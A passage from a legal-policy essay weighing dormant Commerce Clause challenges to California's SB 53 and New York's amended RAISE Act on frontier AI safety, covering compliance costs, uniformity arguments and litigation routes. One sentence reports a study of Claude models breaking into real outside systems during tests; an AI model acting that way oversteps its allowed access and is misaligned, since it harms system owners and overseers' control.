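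New York's administrative costs are more relevant because large frontier developers will have to pay them. The amended act, as printed by the New York Legislature, divides the new office's expenses among them "in pro rata shares" but doesn't give the total or a formula for each company's share. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated the cost of a commission that would oversee certain frontier AI companies under a proposed ballot measure, unrelated to these three laws. The commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, generally covered by fees, assessments and penalties. New York's office has a narrower job, so it will probably cost less.

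The bills' supporters are no more precise. Legislative staff called the requirements not onerous in *SB 1047*, a bill analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That seems to understate the burden of a bill that requires a shutdown capability and outside audits. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, wrote that the bill requires little of large companies beyond what they already do voluntarily. It also claimed that smaller companies would face no burden, which is almost right, except that those training a frontier model have some lighter duties.

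### Being barred from releasing a model

Writing a framework requires staff time and legal fees, but an order against releasing a model could cost a developer its expected revenue and much of what it spent on training. SB 1047 and the June 2025 version of RAISE applied to a newly trained model only if training it cost more than $100 million. Perault and Ramaswamy considered such orders a bigger threat to start-ups than compliance costs, and that seems right for those two bills. a16z also pointed out that businesses relying on a model could suddenly lose access if California's Attorney General had it shut down. Many of those businesses would be in other states, so the burden on interstate commerce would be obvious.

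Uncertainty about what the RAISE Act required would have increased its burden on interstate commerce. Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia, objected in the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze* that the June 2025 text did not explain which safeguards were appropriate or when a risk became unreasonable. A cautious developer might therefore have held back a model that New York's Attorney General would never have challenged. Ebers thought that the companies adapting and deploying a model were often better placed than its developer to judge its risks.

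But the release ban would also have had the largest potential benefit, since it applied only when a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Stopping the model could have been worth far more than the lost revenue if the state was right about the danger, but if it was wrong, users across the country would have lost a useful product with no gain in safety. A judge could hardly have weighed the ban's benefit against its burden on commerce without first deciding how dangerous the model was.

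The amended RAISE Act no longer lets the state block a model because of its risks. A large frontier developer still needs a current disclosure statement to offer a model in New York, but the act does not expressly allow the state's new AI office to refuse a filing because it considers a model unsafe.

At $1,000 a day, the penalty for not filing would reach $365,000 in a year, plus any share of the office's costs that the company owes. Another statute lets New York's Attorney General seek court orders against any business that persistently breaks the law. A judge might therefore order a company that kept refusing to file to stop offering its model in New York, though the company could avoid this by filing.

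SB 53 has no equivalent filing requirement. Under either law, a developer can still promise in its framework to withhold models above a certain level of risk, and the state could then fine it for breaking that promise.

### Costs other than money

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that laws meant to make AI safer could make it less safe, because a small developer that has to assess catastrophic risks may have less time to fix routine problems that affect more people. They also object that developers must assess a model's risks without a comparable assessment of its benefits, which could discourage them from releasing a useful model.

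This second objection has some force against SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, because neither requires an account of benefits. But both let the developer decide whether to release a model, and it can consider whatever benefits it likes. The worry about small teams is weaker now that only large frontier developers have to publish a framework.

a16z raised a further problem in 2024, when SB 1047 would have made developers certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury. It expected lawyers to advise companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the disclosures less informative. It cited research on financial reporting that found analysts make worse decisions once the amount of disclosure passes a certain level. The same could happen under SB 53, though a developer has less reason to pad its reports because the ban on misleading statements exempts those that are reasonable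 and made in good faith.

SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets but requires them to describe what they removed and why. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, worried that even this description could expose business secrets and help competitors. The final law partly addresses this concern by limiting the description to what developers can disclose without defeating the purpose of the redaction.

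Perault and Ramaswamy also count compelled speech as a burden on commerce, whether or not it violates the First Amendment. But a company that brought the same objection as a free speech claim wouldn't have to show any effect on interstate trade.

Their only numerical evidence on competition is a study of Europe's privacy law. It found that small companies' profits fell by 12 percent after the law took effect, compared with less than 5 percent for large companies. The study supports the general claim that regulation can favor big firms, but it is weak evidence about these statutes. Europe's law restricts how small businesses throughout the economy can use personal data, while the AI laws put most of their duties on a handful of large companies. The study may be better evidence of what would happen if a state lowered the thresholds.

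### A numerical illustration

No real estimate of compliance costs exists. But suppose a frontier developer has $500 million in yearly revenue, about the level at which the heavier duties begin, and spends $5 million a year, or 1 percent of its revenue, on complying with a state's law. In the pork case, the producers alleged that production costs would rise by 9.2 percent.

One of these percentages is a share of revenue and the other is an increase in costs, so they are not directly comparable. Suppose a pig farm earns $1 million a year in revenue and spends $900,000. A 9.2 percent increase in its costs would add $82,800, or about 8.3 percent of its revenue, and use up most of its $100,000 profit unless it raised prices. The AI developer would have to spend about $41 million a year on compliance to match that share of revenue.

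Compliance would also take a smaller share of the developer's revenue as the company grew, because a framework does not cost more with each new customer. If revenue rose to $5 billion and compliance costs stayed at $5 million, that share would fall to 0.1 percent.

The $5 million figure is made up, so the example does not prove that real compliance costs are low. But a developer whose costs came to 1 percent of revenue would be asking a court to go well beyond the pork producers' claim, which itself divided the justices. To succeed, it would probably have to show a burden other than compliance spending, such as a delayed release.

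### What the states gain

a16z's main reason for calling the benefits "essentially nil" was that the harms are already illegal. Federal law punishes people who make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. But those laws are aimed at the attacker. They do not generally require the developer whose model helped the attacker to have tested it first or to tell anyone what went wrong, and they are little use against a model acting without human direction.

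Perault and Ramaswamy went further in 2025, saying that the RAISE Act did not include "a single provision" strengthening protection against unsafe or harmful AI. Yet their article quoted the act's requirement of "appropriate safeguards" and warned that New York could stop a release. The June 2025 text did try to prevent harmful use, whether or not it would have succeeded. Their criticism fits the amended act better, because negotiators removed both provisions. Removing them made the act less burdensome but also weakened the state's claim that the act prevents harm directly.

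Wiener's descriptions of his two bills changed in a similar way. At a hearing on SB 1047, according to a CalMatters transcript, he said developers would have to evaluate their models for safety risks and act to reduce any significant ones. His office's statement on SB 53 instead emphasizes publishing safety protocols, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. A court weighing SB 53 would therefore have to decide how much safety benefit comes from information about a danger.

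The legislature explains why it wants the information in its findings in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It cites a concern that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, unless companies develop it carefully. It also says that not all developers report consistently enough to protect the public, and that timely incident reports would let the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerged. New York's legislature made similar findings.

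The best support for these findings is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by the working group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The group's leaders included Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The report recommends more transparency about safety practices, mandatory incident reporting by developers and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It does not endorse a particular bill.

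Wiener's office presented the report as describing "growing evidence" of severe risks, but the passage that the Secure AI Project quoted calls the evidence for some risks "unclear but growing". That wording weakens any claim that a catastrophe is likely. It strengthens the case for SB 53 in particular, because unclear evidence gives more reason to require companies to report what they know and less reason to let a state ban their products.

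A state could also cite Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests, and similar incidents that Meta and Google confirmed. A challenger could reply that SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report on such an incident unless someone was hurt or the model deceived its developer.

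Both sides can cite industry opinion. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) reports that Anthropic was the only major developer to support SB 53 openly, while OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against it. Tran also reports that some prominent opponents of SB 1047, including a16z partner Martin Casado, praised SB 53 as more balanced. Support from a company that must obey the law is decent evidence that the cost of compliance is bearable. It is weaker evidence of a public benefit, since an established developer might welcome rules that burden its rivals more.

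When the states point out that leading developers already publish safety documents, they make both the additional cost and the additional benefit of the law look small. They can answer that the law matters most for companies that have done less. Tran gives the example of xAI, which was criticized for opaque safety testing and a lack of public reporting. A legal duty also stops a company from quietly dropping its safety practices when competition gets tougher.

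### How much of the benefit is local

*Pike* refers to "local" benefits, so a court may not count all the benefits of a state law that prevents a national disaster. In *Edgar v. MITE*, the Supreme Court held that Illinois had no legitimate interest in protecting shareholders who lived elsewhere. A court could respond the same way if California justified SB 53 by the lives it might save in other states.

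With the invented figures above, how often the law must prevent an incident to break even depends on whether savings outside California count. Suppose ten developers each spend $5 million a year, or $50 million in total. If the law prevented one incident causing $1 billion in property damage every 20 years, the savings would equal the cost. But California has only about 11.5 percent of the US population, so if the damage were spread evenly across the country, about $115 million of it would fall in the state. The law would then have to prevent such an incident roughly every two years for the savings on Californians' property alone to equal the cost.

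This calculation leaves out deaths and injuries, which are the main reason for the laws, and an attack on Los Angeles would do a far larger share of its damage in California. It also counts all compliance costs as a burden on interstate commerce, although companies and customers in California would bear some of them. Still, a state's lawyers should be able to explain how the law would make its own residents safer. New York's finding that it needs prompt reports of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" helps, because state officials could act on a warning to protect New Yorkers.

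### What a challenger has to prove

The word "putative" in the *Pike* test helps the states because it means that the court considers the benefits a law is supposed to bring, even if nobody can yet show that it has brought them. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England, held in *Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers v. Gwadosky* (2005) that it doesn't matter whether the benefits eventually appear. On that approach, New York would not have to show that the RAISE Act had already prevented a disaster.

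"Clearly" means the challenger has to show more than that the law's costs exceed its benefits. Ramaswamy and Perault note that a law costing $2 for every $1 of benefit might survive, and ask whether $3 or $4 would be too much. The Supreme Court has never set a ratio. The state wins if the evidence is evenly balanced or shows only that the law is somewhat wasteful.

*Pike* gives challengers some help because the burden a court will tolerate depends partly on whether the state could have achieved its purpose as well with less effect on interstate commerce. Perault and Ramaswamy propose an alternative, prosecuting people who use AI to commit fraud or cause other harm within the state. That would work for many ordinary crimes, but it would probably not serve the state's purpose as well because it is a poor substitute for advance warning of an attack that might kill thousands of people.

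The argument about alternatives would have been stronger against SB 1047. Newsom wrote in his veto message that regulation should rest on empirical evidence, and a challenger could have quoted him against the law. SB 53 now pursues some of the same goals by milder means. If another state copied SB 1047's release ban, that state's lawyers would have to explain why disclosure rules like SB 53's were not enough.

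### Who benefits from the lack of evidence

In April 2026, Ramaswamy and Perault argued that judges almost never have enough data to apply *Pike* properly. They observe that the Court in *Pike* itself called Arizona's interest minimal without offering any method for measuring burdens or benefits. They think courts may therefore uphold costly laws for lack of proof, or strike down useful ones because nobody documented their benefits. The argument is persuasive, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim seven months earlier that the costs of many state AI bills "far outweigh local benefits", which they couldn't have known without that data.

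At trial, the gap should usually help the state, because the challenger has to prove that the burden is clearly excessive. Two Supreme Court decisions from 1981 show how evidence can matter. In *Clover Leaf Creamery*, a trial judge heard conflicting evidence and concluded that Minnesota's ban would not achieve its environmental goals. The Supreme Court upheld the ban anyway, considering the burden on commerce relatively minor. In *Kassel*, the challengers to Iowa's ban on long trucks won after presenting evidence at a 14-day trial that the trucks were as safe as shorter ones and that the law added about $12.6 million a year to trucking companies' costs.

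The gap may help the challenger when the judge decides whether to dismiss the case, because the judge must then accept the complaint's plausible factual claims. A developer could therefore avoid dismissal with a detailed, credible cost estimate, even if the state doubted it, but qualitative descriptions like a16z's would not be enough.

Companies are also better able than the state to supply the missing cost figures. Large frontier developers have had to comply with SB 53 since January 2026, so they should know what they have spent. Ramaswamy and Perault think companies may keep such figures private for fear of reprisals from regulators, and suggest an anonymous reporting system run by the US Department of Commerce. That system could help researchers, but a developer that sues would normally have to present its own costs and let the state's lawyers question them.

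They also want every state AI bill to come with a statement of its expected burdens and benefits and the alternatives legislators rejected, and to be reviewed regularly once it is law. Attorneys general from other states could tell courts about the costs to their own residents. These proposals are sensible, and the first would have improved the record for SB 53, whose floor analysis estimates the state's costs but not developers'.

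The statutes will produce some evidence about benefits, but neither requires a report on what developers spend to comply. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents from January 2027, and New York's new office must do the same from January 2028. The states will cite any serious incidents in the summaries as proof that the laws are needed, while challengers will point to summaries that contain almost nothing.

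## Does frontier AI need a single national rule?

Some critics would object to SB 53 and the RAISE Act even if compliance cost almost nothing. They argue that frontier AI is a national matter, so no state should set terms for building models used nationwide. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who doubts that labs could afford a separate model for each state, has developed this view furthest. Some of his case restates settled law, but much of it would need a new Supreme Court ruling or an act of Congress.

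### National development, local use

Frazier (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, told a House Judiciary subcommittee on September 18, 2025, that the federal government should govern the development of frontier models and that each state should govern how people use them within its borders. Under his proposal, a state could, for example, punish unfair or deceptive uses of a chatbot or set conditions for the AI that its own agencies buy, but it could not tell a lab how to train a model or when to release it.

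He based the rule on three principles: the federal government alone handles matters on which the country's economic and political stability depends, a state's authority ends at its borders, and Americans should not live under laws made by legislators they cannot vote for. His example of a national matter was biological weapons, which AI has made easier to create. He thinks state laws, however well intended, should not get in the way of a national defense.

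Congress clearly has the power to regulate frontier AI. The claim that states may not regulate it even when Congress has done nothing goes much further. States have a general power to protect their residents' health and safety, whereas Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it. A biological attack would also kill people in particular places, and local hospitals and emergency services would have to respond first, so a state has its own reason to want a warning.

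For the second principle, Frazier cites Supreme Court decisions on the equal sovereignty of the states. But *Coyle v. Smith* (1911) was about Congress dictating where Oklahoma could put its capital, and *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) was about Congress making only some states get federal approval for changes to their voting rules. Neither case concerned the effect of one state's laws on another state's residents. *Kansas v. Colorado* (1907), which he also cites, is closer because it was a dispute between two states over the Arkansas River's water, but a rule for dividing a river is of little help in deciding whether California can require a safety report.

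Legal scholars disagree about these limits, as Frazier acknowledges in his footnotes. He cites Mark Rosen for the opposing view and rejects the idea that a state can "set for itself the limit of its regulatory powers". He also cites a 2024 article by Elizabeth Beske on how far the Constitution addresses large states whose regulations spill over into others. In an earlier essay for The Regulatory Review, *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, he conceded that there is little agreement on which clause forbids a state to regulate beyond its borders, but argued that an unclear limit can still be enforceable. That is true, but a judge has to know the source of the limit to know which test to apply.

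Frazier told Congress that a state's size should not give it power over people elsewhere. He noted that Virginia had about a fifth of the country's population at the founding but no more authority over national matters than Delaware. He is right about legal authority, but under *Ross*, states with equal authority can have very unequal effects. California's pork rule, Proposition 12, mattered to farmers elsewhere largely because so many people live in California. Frazier argues that *Ross* is different because Proposition 12 did not change the pork itself, but that distinction helps him only against a law that changes the AI model itself.

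Two points count against his argument about consent, which is appealing because voters in Ohio don't elect the California Legislature. Those voters help elect Congress, which can override California, and the Californian companies that SB 53 covers can lobby their own state legislators.

### Asking Congress for a national rule

Adam Thierer, Frazier's co-author at the R Street Institute, testified at the same hearing. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, Thierer (2025) urged Congress to override state rules on frontier labs and models without waiting for courts to decide which are unconstitutional. Under his proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would oversee the safety of frontier models. States would keep their general consumer protection, discrimination and data security laws, and could still regulate AI in policing,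 schools and elections.

Thierer is asking for new legislation, which Congress could pass without any change in constitutional law. His reasons are mostly practical. He counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country, including over 130 in New York, and expected companies to follow whichever large state was strictest. He also said that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence available to federal agencies. This lack is a decent argument against letting a state decide which models are safe, but a weaker one against requiring companies to report incidents, because the California Legislature allowed officials to pass those reports on to the federal government.

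Thierer's examples of successful national policy include airlines, railroads and medical devices. In each industry, Congress passed a statute limiting what states could do. It would have had less need to do so if the Constitution already required a uniform rule. The railroad safety law he quotes calls for national uniformity "to the extent practicable", but he does not mention that the same section lets a state keep or adopt its own rule until the federal government regulates the subject.

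Congress has not passed a similar statute for frontier AI, and Thierer noted that a proposed moratorium on state AI laws had failed a few months before he testified. The pork producers in *Ross* were in much the same position. Gorsuch wrote that Congress was better equipped than the Court to weigh the competing interests across the country, and that it had so far declined the producers' requests for legislation.

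Some governors who sign state AI laws share Thierer's worry. As Thierer told the subcommittee, Governor Hochul said in September 2025 that different rules in each state were not "a model for inspiring innovation". Her rewrite of the RAISE Act to resemble California's law was consistent with that view.

### The obstruction doctrine

In July 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published *The Obstruction Doctrine* (Frazier 2026), which proposes a way for courts to act even if Congress does not. Before weighing a state law's costs and benefits, a judge would ask whether the law undermines the conditions for a functioning union. A law would fail if it closed off access to the national market, fragmented the rules on a subject that needs a uniform one, or hindered a sustained federal effort.

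Frazier takes all three tests from *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). A Washington resident named Buck wanted to run a bus line between Seattle and Portland. Oregon approved, and he met Washington's vehicle requirements, but Washington officials refused him a certificate because they thought the route already had enough transport. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote for the Supreme Court that the law's main purpose was to prevent competition, not to make the highway safer or preserve it. He added that Washington was choosing who could use the road, judging whether there was enough interstate competition, and defeating the purpose of the federal money that had helped build the highway.

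*Buck* is existing law, and Frazier accepts that it is a dormant Commerce Clause case. His new claim is that *Buck* and later decisions together establish a separate rule, which would survive even though *Ross* narrowed the older tests. He acknowledges that each of his tests rests on a handful of cases and that other scholars still need to ground the doctrine in the Constitution's text and original meaning.

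The best precedent for requiring uniformity is *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945). Arizona limited passenger trains to 14 cars and freight trains to 70, when freight trains elsewhere often had more than 125. Railroads had to break up long trains on the way into Arizona and reassemble them on the way out, and the limits cost them about $1 million a year. The Court struck down the law because it thought any limit on train lengths had to be national, even though Congress had declined to set one. Frazier is therefore right that Congress's silence does not always leave a state free to act.

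But the Court in *Southern Pacific* also weighed the law's benefits. It found the safety gain slight or doubtful, partly because shorter trains meant more trains. The case therefore looks much like the balancing that Frazier wants judges to put second. *Southern Pacific* and several of Frazier's other leading cases also concerned transport. Gorsuch wrote that "Pigs are not trucks or trains" when he set aside such precedents in a footnote in *Ross*.

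Frazier calls the internet and the physical infrastructure of the digital economy the modern equivalents of roads and railways. The comparison would work well against a state law that interrupted an online service as it crossed a border. In The Regulatory Review, he gives the example of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks across many websites. If every state had its own rule on when an agent must identify itself, an agent booking a trip might have to change its behavior from state to state, much as a train had to change length at the Arizona line. The comparison fits less well with a requirement to publish a safety framework, because a lab can publish one without changing anything at a border.

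Frazier relies on *Kassel*, the Iowa truck case, for the test about federal efforts. He infers from decades of federal spending on highways that a state can obstruct a national effort without violating any particular statute. Yet the passage he quotes begins with the concession that, until Congress sets uniform standards, "some burdens associated with state safety regulations must be tolerated". Iowa lost because its safety benefit turned out to be illusory. The Supreme Court also said in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) that a federal restriction can displace state law only if it comes from the Constitution or a valid statute. Frazier could reply that the obstruction doctrine does come from the Constitution, but he would still have to persuade a court of that.

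Frazier applies the doctrine to two of the AI bills. He says the RAISE Act breaks up a subject that needs uniform rules, because a developer cannot train models to several states' requirements at once. But the amended act has no rules on training. Frazier describes the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which the amendments added, but his footnote cites the June 2025 bill. His objection fits that bill's release ban better. If California had also adopted SB 1047, the two states' attorneys general might have disagreed about whether a model was safe enough, and the stricter one could have decided the question for the whole country.

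Frazier objects that SB 1047 would have made access to the California market depend on following rules that Congress had not authorized. Proposition 12 set the same kind of condition for pork producers, and the Supreme Court let it stand in *Ross*. A lower court could not strike down a state law on this ground without contradicting that result.

### Protecting everyone

In The Regulatory Review, Frazier treats remarks by the bills' sponsors as a tacit admission that legislators are trying to regulate beyond their borders. He quotes Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly, as saying it would help keep "everyone in the city, state, country, and world safe", and calls this attitude a "state savior complex". He also quotes Governor Newsom as saying that states cannot wait for a catastrophe before they act, though Newsom wrote that in his message vetoing SB 1047.

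Bores's remark is weak evidence of a constitutional violation. A state can protect outsiders without regulating them. For example, New York could improve New Jersey's air by limiting pollution from its own factories. Bores was also promising nearly the opposite of protectionism. His words could still hurt New York in *Pike* balancing if a court counted only local benefits.

### California and New York compared

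Frazier and Thierer both warn of conflicting state rules. Comparing the texts of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act can show whether a large frontier developer with a model in both states could obey both laws.

| Duty | California's SB 53 | New York's amended RAISE Act | Does one act of compliance satisfy both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | Yes, if the document has the detail New York wants and covers every model California covers |
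| Transparency report | Publish before or at release | Same contents and timing | Yes |
| Summaries of internal-use risks | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts | The same text works, but each state needs its own filing |
| Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | The same report works if the developer files it in both states by New York's deadline |
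| Registration | None | Disclosure statement and a share of the office's costs | No, this is an extra duty in New York |
| Federal standards for incident reports | State may accept an equivalent or stricter standard | Same, but the developer must send New York copies | Only if both states accept the same federal standard |

These duties do not conflict. The New York State Senate's text defines a critical safety incident in the same four ways as SB 53 and requires the same four pieces of information. A developer that reports to both states within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's deadline, and both states let it amend its report when it learns more. New York's deadline will therefore become the national one in practice for many models. This is a mild version of the influence Frazier fears the strictest state will have, and its main drawback is that companies have less time to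 investigate before they report.

New York's clearest addition is a registration requirement, which California doesn't have. Large frontier developers must register with New York by January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and the state had opened registration by mid-November. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of at least 50 percent. Developers must renew the registration statement every two years and update it whenever the information materially changes.

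California's and New York's provisions on federal standards look almost identical but could work differently. Each state may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document only if the federal reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's own, or stricter. A federal rule that gave companies ten days to report an incident would be stricter than California's deadline but probably too lenient for New York. In either state, the federal standard could replace only the rules on incident reporting, so a developer would still need a framework and a transparency report.

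SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The RAISE Act has no such exception. A lab whose defense contract forbade it to disclose an incident might be excused from reporting it in California but have to rely on other legal protections in New York. SB 53 also has an exception for cases where federal law preempts it, but this adds little because federal law would prevail anyway.

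California and New York could also each seek a fine from a company for breaking the same promise in its framework. Each statute makes its duties cumulative with those under other laws, and neither reduces a fine because another state has already collected one.

### Many small tolls

The better argument for a national rule is that state duties could accumulate even if they are compatible. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), Hoover economist Patrick McLaughlin calls this the "50-state tollbooth problem" and compares it to shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany. The comparison suits New York's act, which charges developers for the cost of supervising them. If all 50 states adopted SB 53's requirement to file summaries of internal-use risks, a lab on the default quarterly schedule would file 200 a year. Most would be copies of the same document, so filing them would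 be more tedious than expensive unless states began requiring different things.

In 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which has definitions and duties similar to those in California and New York but also requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other states requires these audits. The firm also says Illinois has stronger whistleblower rules than California, but SB 53 already requires the anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that the firm describes. A lab could undergo the Illinois audit without breaching either of the other laws, though it would have to pay for the audit.

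So far the states have mostly copied one another. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, including in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". Frazier would object that a few states are setting this national standard. But a developer that supports the standard would find it hard to convince a judge that the laws make a national market unworkable.

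States could also reduce the duplication themselves. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that they exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The RAISE Act lets New York's office send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. But a single filing would be enough only if the other states agreed to accept it in place of the filings they require.

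The laws are compatible now, but California may soon change that. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* that on November 18, 2026, Newsom proposed giving the state emergency power to shut down AI systems, along with baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and a cap on AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Two weeks later, Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that Newsom was planning an order to help agencies put new AI rules into effect faster. Unless California limited a shutdown to its own users, it could deprive New Yorkers of a model their state allows. Frazier's case for a single national rule would be much stronger against a law with that shutdown power than against SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act.

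## How the dispute could reach a court

News searches on December 6, 2026, found no Commerce Clause suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, although one could have been filed without press coverage. The closest comparison is a suit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed in April 2026 over a Colorado AI law. Colorado repealed the law before a judge ruled on any of xAI's claims.

### A developer suing first

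Under *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a developer can sue before it breaks the law or is fined if it plans to do something the law arguably forbids and faces a credible threat of enforcement. Money it must spend to comply also counts as an injury. A large frontier developer that sells in California could easily show such an injury, since it has had duties under SB 53 since January 2026.

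States are generally immune from private suits in federal court, so the developer would sue the official who enforces the law, as *Ex parte Young* (1908) allows. That official is the Attorney General in California and, for most of the RAISE Act, in New York. The head of New York's Department of Financial Services enforces the RAISE Act's provisions on disclosure statements and fees.

The companies that can most easily sue don't have the best territorial arguments. A San Francisco lab bears the cost of complying with SB 53, but it generally can't argue that the law is invalid because of how it treats a lab in Texas. A Texas lab with no business in California has the better argument but may struggle to show that it faces a threat of enforcement. If California's Attorney General told the court that SB 53 doesn't cover such a company, the case would probably end there. If he took no position,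 a federal judge could pause the case until state courts had interpreted the statute, following *Railroad Commission v. Pullman* (1941). The Ninth Circuit could also ask the California Supreme Court to interpret it.

Start-ups below the $500 million revenue threshold may not be able to sue, because the attorney general can't seek the statutory fines from them. In *California v. Texas* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who objected to the federal requirement to have health insurance lacked standing, because Congress had cut the penalty to zero and nobody could enforce the requirement against them. A start-up would have a better chance in New York, where the Attorney General can seek court orders over persistent violations. Still, the small open-weight developers that a16z worries about most would be among the weakest plaintiffs.

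A developer could instead wait for the state to bring an enforcement case, then argue in defense that the law is unconstitutional. The drawback is that it would probably have to make that argument in state court, because federal judges usually stay out of the dispute once such a case has begun, a rule that grew out of *Younger v. Harris* (1971).

A Texas lab might prefer to sue California's Attorney General at home, but a Texas court may not have jurisdiction over him. In *Stroman Realty v. Wercinski* (2008), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, held that a Texas company could not sue an Arizona regulator in Texas under the Commerce Clause. In 2020, the same court allowed a Texas suit against New Jersey's attorney general because he had sent a Texas company a letter ordering it to stop publishing gun designs. Unless California sends a Texas lab a similar demand, the lab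 will probably have to sue in California, where the Ninth Circuit's narrow view of extraterritoriality applies.

### Trade associations, investors and other states

Companies that don't want to be the named opponent of a safety law can leave the suit to a trade association. *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), a dormant Commerce Clause case about North Carolina's apple-labeling rules, set the test for when an association can sue on its members' behalf. At least one member must be able to sue on its own, the suit must be relevant to the association's purpose, and the case must not require individual members to take part.

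That last condition could be a problem for a *Pike* claim. To measure the RAISE Act's burden, a judge will want to know what particular developers spend to comply, so those developers may have to produce their records and answer questions about them. An argument that the statute's wording reaches too far needs much less evidence from members.

In November 2026, the technology trade group NetChoice asked a federal judge to strike down a New York law before it begins requiring social media platforms to show mental health warnings, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. NetChoice reportedly argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to deliver the state's message. A challenger to the RAISE Act could also sue before that law's requirements begin, but under the Commerce Clause.

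a16z probably couldn't sue in its own name. Courts generally don't let an investor sue over an injury to a company it has invested in, so it would need one of its portfolio companies or an association to bring the case.

Other states have had little success suing on behalf of their residents. Missouri and five other states challenged California's rules on the housing of egg-laying hens, and in 2017 the Ninth Circuit held that the states lacked standing because egg farmers could have sued for themselves. The same reasoning would count against a suit by Texas on behalf of AI labs based there.

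### What a win would remove

| Ruling | What the state could no longer do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 can't apply to one lab's private work in Texas | Demand internal-use reports from that lab about that work | The lab's other duties, and every duty of other developers |
| One provision is invalid for all the plaintiffs | Enforce that provision against them | The rest of the statute, under its severability clause |
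| The whole statute is invalid | Enforce any of it against the plaintiffs | The text, until the legislature repeals it |
| New York can't exempt only its own universities | Treat local universities better than others | Possibly every duty, now without the exemption |

A challenge to the RAISE Act's exemption for universities in New York could succeed without freeing anyone from the law. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court found an unconstitutional exception in the federal ban on robocalls, but it removed the exception and kept the ban. A judge could likewise remove the university exemption and leave the rest of the RAISE Act in force.

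Even a broad ruling might protect only the companies that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to block a government policy more broadly than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. But an appeals court decision would bind the trial judges below it, and other labs could sue and cite it.

A developer would probably ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops enforcement while the case continues. The developer would have to show that it was likely to win and that a later judgment couldn't repair the harm. Compliance costs may count as irreparable, since a state's immunity normally prevents a company from recovering them. But a company that has followed SB 53 for eleven months without complaint will find it hard to persuade a judge that the matter is urgent.

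A plaintiff that wins can also recover its legal fees from the losing state official if a court orders it, because *Dennis v. Higgins* (1991) allows Commerce Clause suits under the federal civil rights statute. But under *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), a plaintiff can't recover fees if it gets only a preliminary injunction before the state repeals the law.

### The federal government's own campaign

President Trump's December 2025 executive order on a national AI policy framework directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The research group LawAI explains that the order points to two main theories, the dormant Commerce Clause and preemption by existing federal regulations, and leaves the department free to use others. The department set up its AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026. (A Dille (2026) article, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*,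 is about a different group, which coordinates enforcement over AI misuse.)

The order gave the Department of Commerce until March 11 to publish an evaluation naming "onerous" state laws that it could refer to the Task Force. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* says Commerce was to focus on laws that make models alter truthful outputs or compel disclosures that may violate the First Amendment. SB 53 and the RAISE Act compel disclosures but don't regulate outputs. The order names only Colorado's law.

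Commerce still hadn't released the list by June 22, when the Washington Legal Foundation published a commentary by Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom (2026). The Federal Communications Commission couldn't consider a national disclosure standard until the list came out. The FTC, which had missed its own deadline, argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law implicitly overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Public comments on the proposal were due by July 31.

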